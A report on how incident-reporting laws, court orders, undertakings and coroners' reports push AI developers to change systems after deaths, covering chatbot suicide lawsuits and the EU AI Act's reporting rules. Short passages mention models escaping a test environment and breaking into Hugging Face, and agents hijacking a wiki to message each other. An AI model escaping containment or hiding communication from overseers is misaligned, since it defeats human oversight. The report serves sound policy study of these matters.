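# Making AI Developers Learn from Fatal Incidents: Reports, Court Orders and Undertakings

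## From a death to a changed AI system: the steps and the people involved

A fatal AI incident is a death to which an AI system contributed or is credibly alleged to have contributed. The dead so far include chatbot users, drivers and pedestrians. After such a death, the developer (the company that trains the AI model or offers it to the public) may change the system to make similar deaths less likely. Three kinds of legal mechanism can press it to do so: mandatory reports about the death, court-supervised orders, and undertakings, which are promises a company makes to a regulator. Few AI cases have got far enough to show how well any of these works, so much of the evidence comes from older fields such as medical devices, road vehicles and coroners' courts.

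### Three deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone and found long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 26 August they sued the company for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Neither side disputes that he talked to ChatGPT about suicide. The parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its protections. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and no court has ruled on the dispute. The company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

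The second case concerns medication. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI that October. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported that Wan had been averaging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT and saw it as a friend. The parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported their claim that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. Dupré's headline presents the coaching as fact, but it has not been proved. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court has tested the claim that the reduced dose contributed to her death. Proving that claim will require medical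 evidence as well as chat logs, since by the family's own account she had been having near-daily seizures from about 2021, while still on medication.

The third is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S in "Autopilot" mode failed to detect a truck crossing its path, and the car's owner died. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes this as the first recorded death involving a self-driving car, though Autopilot was a driver-assistance feature and the owner was supposed to be watching the road. Here the software's failure is well established, but responsibility is disputed. Critics of how people respond to such crashes complain that the human operator usually gets the blame despite having little control over the system.

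The crash case applies only partly to chatbots. In both, a developer can change software that is already in use. But a car that fails to detect a truck has failed at a task everyone can define, and transport agencies have experienced investigators who publish their findings. If a chatbot contributes to a death, it does so through the person's own decisions, over weeks or months of text stored mostly on the developer's servers.

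### What has to happen, and who does it

Seven things have to happen before a death changes an AI system in a lasting way, and nobody is in charge of the whole sequence. Someone notices the link between the death and the system, someone keeps the evidence, an investigator finds a cause, someone specifies a change, the developer makes it, someone checks it, and the change carries over to the next model release.

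The family is usually first to notice that a chatbot was involved in a death. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reported on a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. If relatives in such a case never open the chat history, the death is recorded as a suicide with no connection to AI. Police and coroners (the officials who investigate unexplained deaths) are involved early and could check the chat history too, if they think of it. The developer is badly placed to notice, because an account that stops being used looks the same whatever the reason. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers might refer threats against other people to the police but that it did not refer self-harm cases, for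 privacy reasons. The company therefore lacks one obvious way to learn of a death.

The evidence includes the conversation, any warnings that the developer's monitoring raised, the exact version of the model, and the instructions it was running under. Families may have the conversation but almost never have the rest. Even the transcripts can be disputed. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the Raines had published selected portions that needed more context, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal; the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. The product also keeps changing. Adam Raine had used GPT-4o, but by the time his parents sued, OpenAI had already made GPT-5 the default, so anyone who opened ChatGPT to see how it behaved would have been testing a different system.

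Officials investigating a death look for different kinds of cause. A coroner asks how the person came to die, a court asks whether the developer's product or conduct legally caused the death, and a regulator asks whether the company broke a rule. None of them has to establish what an engineer needs to know, which is what part of the training or which safeguard failed. OpenAI offered a technical explanation in its August post, in general terms and without conceding anything about the Raine case. The company wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It also said that its classifiers, the programs that sort messages by risk, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

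A diagnosis of that kind suggests where a change could be made. It could be in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves towards users, or in a deployment safeguard, a protection around the model such as a classifier, an age check or human review. The changes the Raines want are mostly safeguards, and only the developer can make them. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they want age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and conversations that end automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up.

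Checking is the easiest step to leave out. The Raines also ask for quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. A change that passes its audit can still be lost when the developer trains a new model. Companies guard against this by adding the failure to the tests they run on every new model. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its existing tests for suicide and self-harm. The Raines allege a failure at this point. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports their claim that OpenAI "intentionally" weakened its self-harm safeguards before Adam died.

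### Three ways to apply legal pressure

Mandatory reports come in two forms. The first is made under a reporting duty, which obliges a company to tell an authority about an incident within a set time. The European Union's AI Act imposes this duty for a "serious incident", meaning an AI incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or another listed grave harm. Nobody has to sue for the duty to apply, but somebody at the company has to know about the death. A company that breaks a reporting duty generally risks a fine. The second form is a prevention of future deaths (PFD) report, a statutory warning that a coroner in England and Wales can send to a body that could reduce a risk of further deaths. The recipient must reply, and risks embarrassment if it doesn't. Both forms require information, but neither by itself obliges anyone to change a model.

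Court orders start with a plaintiff, who may be a bereaved family or a government. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Plaintiffs can ask for money, an injunction (an order to do something or to stop doing it), or both. In its case against the chatbot company Character.AI, Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits (Bloomberg Law, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). The two sides may also agree terms and have the court enter them as its own order, called a consent judgment. A company that defies an injunction or a consent judgment is in contempt of court and faces penalties that can mount until it complies. The drawback is that getting an order can take a long time. In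 August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, the judge handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

The regulator moves first, usually by opening an investigation, and the company then offers undertakings, which are promises made in the hope of avoiding a lawsuit or a penalty. Undertakings can cover anything the two sides agree to, including design changes and outside checks, which makes them quicker and more flexible than a trial. If the statute makes an undertaking enforceable, the regulator can take the company to court for breaking it. Otherwise, it is little more than a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it.

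### Replying, implementing and having an effect

Keeping three measures separate makes it harder to call any of these mechanisms a success by picking the most favourable number. The reply rate is the share of required reports or replies that companies and other recipients submit, on time or at all. The implementation rate is the share of recommended, promised or ordered changes that they carry out. The effect is the measured change in harm afterwards.

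In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), dated a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI said that within a month parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' and be notified when the system detected acute distress. ConsumerAffairs reported that by November the company had introduced linked accounts and was gradually rolling out the controls, with alerts that parents "may" receive for high-risk chats. This counts towards implementation, but it doesn't show whether fewer teenagers have come to harm as a result.

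### What developers do without an order

OpenAI's work on distressed users began before the lawsuit. In an earlier post, the company had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and had announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The work sped up from late August 2025. Besides the parental controls, the company planned to pass conversations showing acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. In October it reported on an updated GPT-5, which more than 170 clinicians had helped it train and assess.

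| Area | Automated test score, August version → October version | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in failing answers in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | 42% | about 80% |

These are large improvements, but the automated tests use conversations that OpenAI picked because models tend to fail on them, so a score of 91% does not mean that 9% of ordinary replies about suicide go wrong. OpenAI also defined what counts as a good answer and ran the tests itself. The clinicians are a partial check on that, although any two of them agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time. Every column measures what the model writes rather than its effect, which here means what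 happened to the people reading it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is a very large group in a user base of hundreds of millions. Nobody has published how many of them later died, before or after the update.

In 2026 OpenAI described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, where it had admitted its safeguards were weakest. In a later post, it reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default model, again according to its own assessment.

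Character.AI went further but took longer. Its users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. The same day, the company introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, after several more lawsuits, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat from 25 November 2025, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce a new system for checking ages, as Fortune (2025) reported. Character.AI and Google have since agreed in principle to settle several families' cases, without admitting liability.

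Whether the company has fully carried this out is disputed. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s there. But Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the platform lacks meaningful age verification and effective chat filters, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

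Two companies under intense scrutiny are a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Richards and colleagues studied a wider sample using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about harm and near-harm from AI systems. Their March 2025 copy contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The database's editors had marked 163 of those reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Richards and colleagues read them and found that only five met the database's own definition, a public official response from the organisation allegedly responsible. The others were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators, or remarks that journalists and regulators had extracted from the company, which often blamed a user or a supplier. In the five official responses, including Microsoft's blog post about its abusive chatbot Tay, the companies said they intended to learn but didn't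 explain what they had learned or would do differently.

The database covers every sort of harm, from deepfake scams to biased image generators, so five in 163 is not a reply rate for fatal incidents. It also depends on English-language news and a few very active contributors. No law required these companies to reply, and a company may fix a fault without saying so, leaving no record of the repair in the database. The comparisons within the sample are more useful. Companies that both built and ran the system accounted for 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response, so knowing exactly who was responsible did not help much. The researchers found that seven of their incidents had harmed users and received a response. In three of them, public authorities had held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. In the others, the response was mostly insubstantial.

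### Is publicity enough?

Those who would leave the matter to publicity and the market can point to how quickly companies have responded. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and Character.AI changed its product the day it was sued. The courts have not yet ordered OpenAI to do anything in the Raine case. Developers also know their own systems and can try a fix, measure it and revise it within weeks, which is hard to do under the fixed wording of an injunction. Companies sometimes respond to pressure even when they are not ordered to change. In October 2025, eSafety sent four companion-chatbot companies transparency notices that required information but not design changes. Some of the companies then improved their age checks, and one, Chub AI, withdrew from Australia.

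But hardly any of this came from publicity alone. The notices came from a regulator with legal powers. Character.AI shut minors out of open-ended chat amid lawsuits and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, observed that the move may also protect it from further legal action. It is unclear how much companies would change voluntarily without the prospect of a court order. Richards and colleagues found that companies engaged seriously when a regulator had jurisdiction and superficially or not at all when none did. This suggests they would not change much, though seven incidents are thin support for a general rule.

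A company that earns more when people talk to its product for longer also has a lasting commercial reason to relax a safeguard once attention moves elsewhere. A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If the safeguard is only a voluntary commitment, nobody has the power to stop the company from relaxing it.

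The developer also chooses which changes to make. The plans that OpenAI published between August and October 2025 include the parental controls that the Raines want, but not automatically ending conversations when suicide methods come up, or quarterly audits by an independent monitor. There may be good clinical reasons against ending conversations, though it is harder to think of any against the audits. Cutting off someone in distress could itself do harm, and lawyers for the families suing Character.AI raised a similar worry about teenagers who suddenly lost a chatbot they depended on.

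## Legal duties on developers to report deaths

Without a reporting duty, a developer decides for itself whether a death calls for a response. A duty to report takes away some of that discretion, because an authority learns of the death early. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind most chatbots, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed reporting laws. But legislators had other disasters in mind, and most of these laws would not oblige a developer to report a suicide that followed months of chatbot use.

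### Article 73, step by step

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* places the duty to report on the "provider" of a "high-risk" AI system. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The high-risk category covers AI that forms part of the safety equipment of certain regulated products, such as lifts, and AI intended for uses on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the ranking of emergency calls. A system does not become high-risk in law because it proves dangerous. A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the list, even if many people confide in it, unless a company offers it for one of the listed uses.

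Several other kinds of AI that could kill someone are also wholly or mostly outside the duty. Cars and aircraft have their own safety rules, so Article 73 does not apply to the AI inside them, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). Under Article 73, makers of medical devices, and of AI that helps run water, gas or electricity supplies, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require incident reports in those fields. Article 73 would therefore have covered none of the three deaths described earlier (Adam Raine's, Bowen Wan's and the Tesla driver's), even if they had happened in Europe with the law fully in effect.

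Organisations that use a high-risk system in their work, which the Act calls deployers, must tell the provider about a serious incident. The draft guidance gives them 24 hours. If a deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. Someone using a chatbot at home is not a deployer. Their family can complain to the authorities but has no formal role in the reporting procedure.

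An indirect link between the system and the death counts. Under the European Commission's draft, the test is whether the death would have happened as it did without the incident or malfunction. The system may only have misled someone else, as in the draft's example of a faulty analysis of a medical scan that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The provider must report most incidents once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, but after a death it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

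The draft then narrows this by excluding harm that results from "wrong, unexpected use" or from unexpected errors by users, though foreseeable misuse still counts. If this test ever applied to chatbots, a developer would struggle to call suicidal conversations unexpected if, like OpenAI, it publishes estimates of how many users have them each week.

The provider must report a death no later than ten days after the provider or deployer "becomes aware of the serious incident". The limit for most other incidents is 15 days. The provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and complete it later. But Article 73 does not specify what a company must know to count as aware. A provider might read about a death in March and only conclude in June that its system had played a part. The draft reporting form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act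 (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for the date of detection and the date when the company realised the incident was reportable, so the Commission evidently expects a gap between them. If the ten days run from the later date, a company that is slow to investigate gets more time to report.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73 sets no standard for the correction, and the company is investigating itself. The article does protect some evidence, because the provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, the changes to consider include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs. A rule like this would have been useful in the Raine case, since OpenAI had changed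 ChatGPT's default model by the time the parents sued. It shouldn't delay an urgent repair, because the company only has to give notice, not get permission.

The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) in the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which under EU product-safety law can include ordering a withdrawal or recall if the risk is serious. It must also tell the Commission about the incident, whether or not it has acted.

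The arrangements differ when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, put most such systems under the exclusive supervision of the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office receives the report and passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the person died. To find out more, it can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, make the company keep data, and bring in outside experts. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of turnover. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of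 average daily turnover on a company that ignores its decisions.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

In practice, Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, and some online copies of the Act still give that date, but in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus postponed three sections of another part of the Act, Chapter III. Those sections will now start on 2 December 2027 for AI with a listed use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons the European Union gave were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

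Read literally, Article 73 has applied since August, because it is not in Chapter III and the Omnibus does not name it among the postponed provisions. However, it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, so it currently binds no one. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting duty itself in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. That reading is sensible, although the Omnibus could have stated it explicitly.

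Systems on the market before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lift controller might go unchanged, and so stay exempt, for many years. AI developers retrain their models far more often, so whether their systems stay exempt will depend largely on how large a change regulators treat as significant.

The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026. Parts of it seem unfinished. A sentence about when companies should communicate with certification bodies breaks off after a colon, and the passage on the Commission's own role is a single line mentioning an alert system. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but it may change.

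### The duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act, which is already in force, separately requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". In practice, these are the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty applies whatever the model is used for, so it covers chatbots that Article 73 leaves out.

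The National Law Review noted that the Omnibus left this duty on its original timetable. The duty began in August 2025, and the law firm Reed Smith dates the start of formal enforcement to 2 August 2026. The statute sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, allows ten days for an initial report on a death. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

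It is less clear whether one suicide counts as a serious incident. The Act defines that term only for AI systems, meaning finished products, while Article 55 is about models. The European Commission's draft refers providers to the code of practice and to separate guidelines for the term's meaning. If the ordinary definition carries over, a single death is enough, even if its link to the AI is indirect. A developer could reply that Article 55 exists to control systemic risks, which are large-scale by definition, and that one person's death is not such a risk. No court has decided the point, but the argument for reporting is stronger, because the definition refers to "the death of a person" and sets no minimum number.

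Lawyers have found similar uncertainty in a case in which nobody died. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

### California, New York and the US road-safety regulator

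California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require reports of "critical safety incidents". In California these are:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon;
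- death or injury resulting from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour);
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has since 2021 used a much simpler trigger that doesn't require companies to decide whether the software was to blame. Its standing order requires them to report certain crashes, including all fatal ones, if an automated-driving or driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

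| Rule | Trigger after a death | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suspected causal link to a high-risk system | 10 days | National authority or AI Office | No duty to publish reports | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 10 days under the code | AI Office | No duty to publish reports | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
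| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
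| NHTSA standing order | Fatal crash with the system on in the last 30 seconds | 5 days (1 day before June 2025) | NHTSA | Data on each crash, with some details withheld | About $28,000 per violation per day, up to about $139 million |

### The same suicide under each rule

Suppose someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. The family finds the conversations and sends them to the developer, a large company whose model exceeds all the computing thresholds. The developer now knows about the death and has been told of a possible link to the chatbot.

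If the person lived in the EU, Article 55 probably requires a report. Article 73 doesn't, and it won't in 2028 either unless the EU adds such chatbots to the high-risk list. Even the Article 55 duty depends on the developer accepting that its model may have contributed to the death. A company that denies in court that its chatbot caused a death will be reluctant to report that possibility to a regulator.

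If the person lived in California, SB 53 almost certainly doesn't apply. Nobody stole the model and only one person died. The nearest fit is "loss of control", but a chatbot that replies to a user in its normal service is not out of control in any ordinary sense. A lawyer might try to argue that it was, if its safeguards had failed over a long conversation. Even fifty-one separate suicides would not be a catastrophe under this law, because the deaths have to come from a single incident. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite an earlier comparison of SB 53 with the EU rules that identified this gap, finding no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. The result would be the same in New York under the RAISE Act.

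Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to requiring developers to report deaths. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These figures will show how often this safeguard operated, but not how many of the referred users died.

The NHTSA order requires a company to report even one death involving its driver-assistance system within five days, whatever the company thinks caused it. The order doesn't cover chatbots, but a law could adapt part of its design by requiring AI developers to report any death they learn of where the person had discussed suicide with the chatbot in, say, the previous month. Developers would no longer be judging their own responsibility. They would also report many deaths that the chatbot did nothing to bring about, because people at risk of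 suicide use chatbots as everyone else does. An authority would need staff to sort through the reports and strict rules for handling some extremely private conversations. Deaths that the developer never hears of would still go unreported, whereas a car can often transmit a record of its own crash.

### Do companies report on time?

The largest body of evidence comes from medical devices. US manufacturers generally must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Everhart and colleagues (2025), in the *BMJ*, examined more than 4.4 million initial reports the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, including 13,587 about deaths. They compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

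They found that 71.0% of the reports arrived within 30 days, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Among reports with valid dates, about 84% were on time. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could have made a large difference by pursuing a few companies.

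These figures could have been worse for a system in which companies report on themselves. But most of the reports were about malfunctions, so the 71% on-time rate can't be taken as the rate for deaths. The manufacturer also supplies the date from which the deadline is counted. And the study could only examine reports that companies had filed, so it could not detect incidents they never reported.

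AI developers would probably be worse than device makers at reporting deaths at first. Device makers have had decades of practice, and US hospitals are legally required to report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. No institution has a comparable duty to tell a chatbot company that one of its users has died. The FDA's wording, "may have caused or contributed to", would still suit AI well, because it sets a low threshold and has produced millions of reports.

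Even companies with plenty of data can report crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after noticing numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla submitted some in a single batch and others gradually. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA investigated the cause and extent of the delays, and whether any reports were still missing or incomplete. Reports can also be on time but misleading. The robotaxi company Cruise had already signed a consent order with NHTSA for leaving important facts out of its reports on one crash.

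NHTSA could spot the delays because each report includes the date of the crash. A crash that a company never reports to the agency is harder to find, but it may still leave a police report, an insurance claim and a damaged car. After a suicide, the death certificate is unlikely to mention any software involved.

### How many reports there have been under the AI laws

No authority has published a count of reports. California's first summary is due in 2027, New York's law has not taken effect, and Article 73 currently binds no one. A few filings under Article 55 have become public. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted a report about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki and using it to message each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A spokesperson said that such reports "are not just a tick-box" but would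 not say when this one had arrived. The incident happened in the spring of 2026 and the Commission confirmed the report in September, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, as Bastians and Herbosch note, but neither case involved a death.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected. A regulator confident that developers were reporting every serious incident would have less need to ask, though the Commission may have wanted to know about incidents too minor to require a report.

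Other countries can't fill the gap. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, excluding the US and China, as of 30 July 2026. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Most reporting duties came from older regimes, which tend to bind companies that use AI, such as platforms and supervised firms, rather than the developer that trained the model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Both surveys record what rules and institutions exist, so a country can do well in them without having received any reports.

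Even with a count of reports, calculating a reply rate would require the number of deaths that developers were legally obliged to report, which nobody knows. That number depends on whether an AI system contributed to each death, which few investigations examine, and often on what the developer knew or suspected, which only the developer can say. Public databases don't provide this number. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite, but that total is not limited to deaths. Lawsuits cover only cases where the family found the conversations and then a lawyer. If the AI Office receives no reports of deaths in a given year, an outsider can't tell whether there were none to report or whether developers did not report them.

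The AI Office could partly check whether developers comply by looking at deaths in Europe where a family has served a lawsuit on the developer or a coroner has written to it. In those cases, the developer can't plausibly say it was unaware of the death or the suspected link. The Office could look up whether it received a report on each death, and how quickly. This would miss deaths that never reach a court or a coroner, but it would give the first real figure on compliance.

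## Coroners' reports and the duty to reply

Reporting duties depend on a developer recognising that its system may have played a part in a death. An inquest starts from the death, whatever the developer knows or admits. If the inquest reveals a continuing danger, a coroner in England and Wales must send a prevention of future deaths (PFD) report to someone able to reduce that danger. By the end of 2019 the judiciary's website held more than 3,000 of these reports, so there is far more evidence about them than about the AI reporting laws, although most of it comes from hospitals and other health services.

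### From the inquest to the reply

An inquest is a public hearing to establish who died, and when, where and how. Nobody is on trial, and the coroner can't decide whether anyone is legally liable. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths*, the Chief Coroner (the judge who leads the coroners of England and Wales) explains what may follow an inquest.

A coroner must send a prevention of future deaths (PFD) report if the investigation raises a concern that circumstances creating a risk of other deaths will occur or continue, and the coroner believes that someone should act to reduce the risk. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The danger need not have contributed to the death under investigation, so a coroner who found dangerous chatbot replies could report them without deciding whether they had influenced the person who died. A family suing the developer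 has to prove that link, and even Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a suspected link.

Whether someone should act is more a matter of opinion, and the High Court has accepted that two coroners could reasonably reach opposite conclusions on the same facts. A coroner may also consider whether the recipient is likely to act.

Coroners have no duty to gather evidence just for a PFD report, and the Chief Coroner discourages them from lengthening an inquest to do so. A coroner investigating a chatbot user's death might therefore never ask which classifier missed a warning, unless the answer would help explain how the person died.

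The report sets out concerns but does not prescribe remedies. A coroner may propose that an organisation review a procedure or its training, but may not suggest what the review should conclude. If the evidence supported it, a coroner could tell a developer that its safeguards seemed to weaken in long conversations, but could not tell it to end such conversations automatically, which is one of the changes Adam Raine's parents want. This restriction is sensible in that coroners don't design software, but it leaves outsiders with no specified change to compare with what the company eventually does.

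The coroner should usually send the report within ten working days of the end of the inquest, to someone senior enough to act on it. If the danger is urgent, the coroner can send it before the inquest finishes. The recipient then has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner grants an extension. In the reply, the recipient must describe what they have done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why they propose to do nothing. A recipient who thinks the report is based on a mistake can say so in the reply, but the coroner has no power to withdraw the report.

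The Chief Coroner normally publishes both the report and the reply, after removing most personal details and anything that could help someone cause a death. Under the policy in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, however, a reply may stay off the website if the necessary cuts would make it unclear, or if it tries to challenge the coroner's decisions.

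According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs*, the coroner's role ends once the report is issued, and coroners do not assess whether replies are adequate or penalise anyone for failing to reply. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* (Anis, Heneghan and colleagues, 2021) found no system for enforcing the duty to reply or for auditing what recipients do afterwards. A hospital or a developer could therefore promise a new safeguard by June, miss the date, and hear nothing more from the coroner.

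An organisation can avoid a PFD report by fixing the problem before the inquest ends. If it has already taken appropriate action, the coroner no longer has grounds to call for action. This rewards early repairs, but it may be hard to apply to AI. Inquests often take a year or more, so a coroner could easily be examining a model that, like the one Adam Raine used, is no longer the default. The developer would say that its newer model is safer, perhaps citing its own test scores, and the coroner would have to decide whether that was enough.

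### How many recipients reply

PFD reports are rare. Bindmans' *Annex 1 to Claimants Skeleton Argument* (2025), a court filing by a law firm acting for a claimant, puts them at about 1.5% of inquests, or some 569 reports.

In one of the more careful studies of replies, Anis and colleagues screened all 3,037 reports published between July 2013 and December 2019. They picked out 113 about people with cardiovascular disease whose deaths involved blood-thinning drugs or the lack of them. Coroners had sent these reports to 181 recipients, counting an organisation once for each report it received. The researchers then looked for each reply on the judiciary's website.

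| Recipient | Reports received | Replies published | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS bodies | 118 | 60 | 51% |
| Professional bodies and regulators | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Government | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Care homes | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Medical societies and royal colleges | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Private companies | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Others | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| All | 181 | 72 | 40% |

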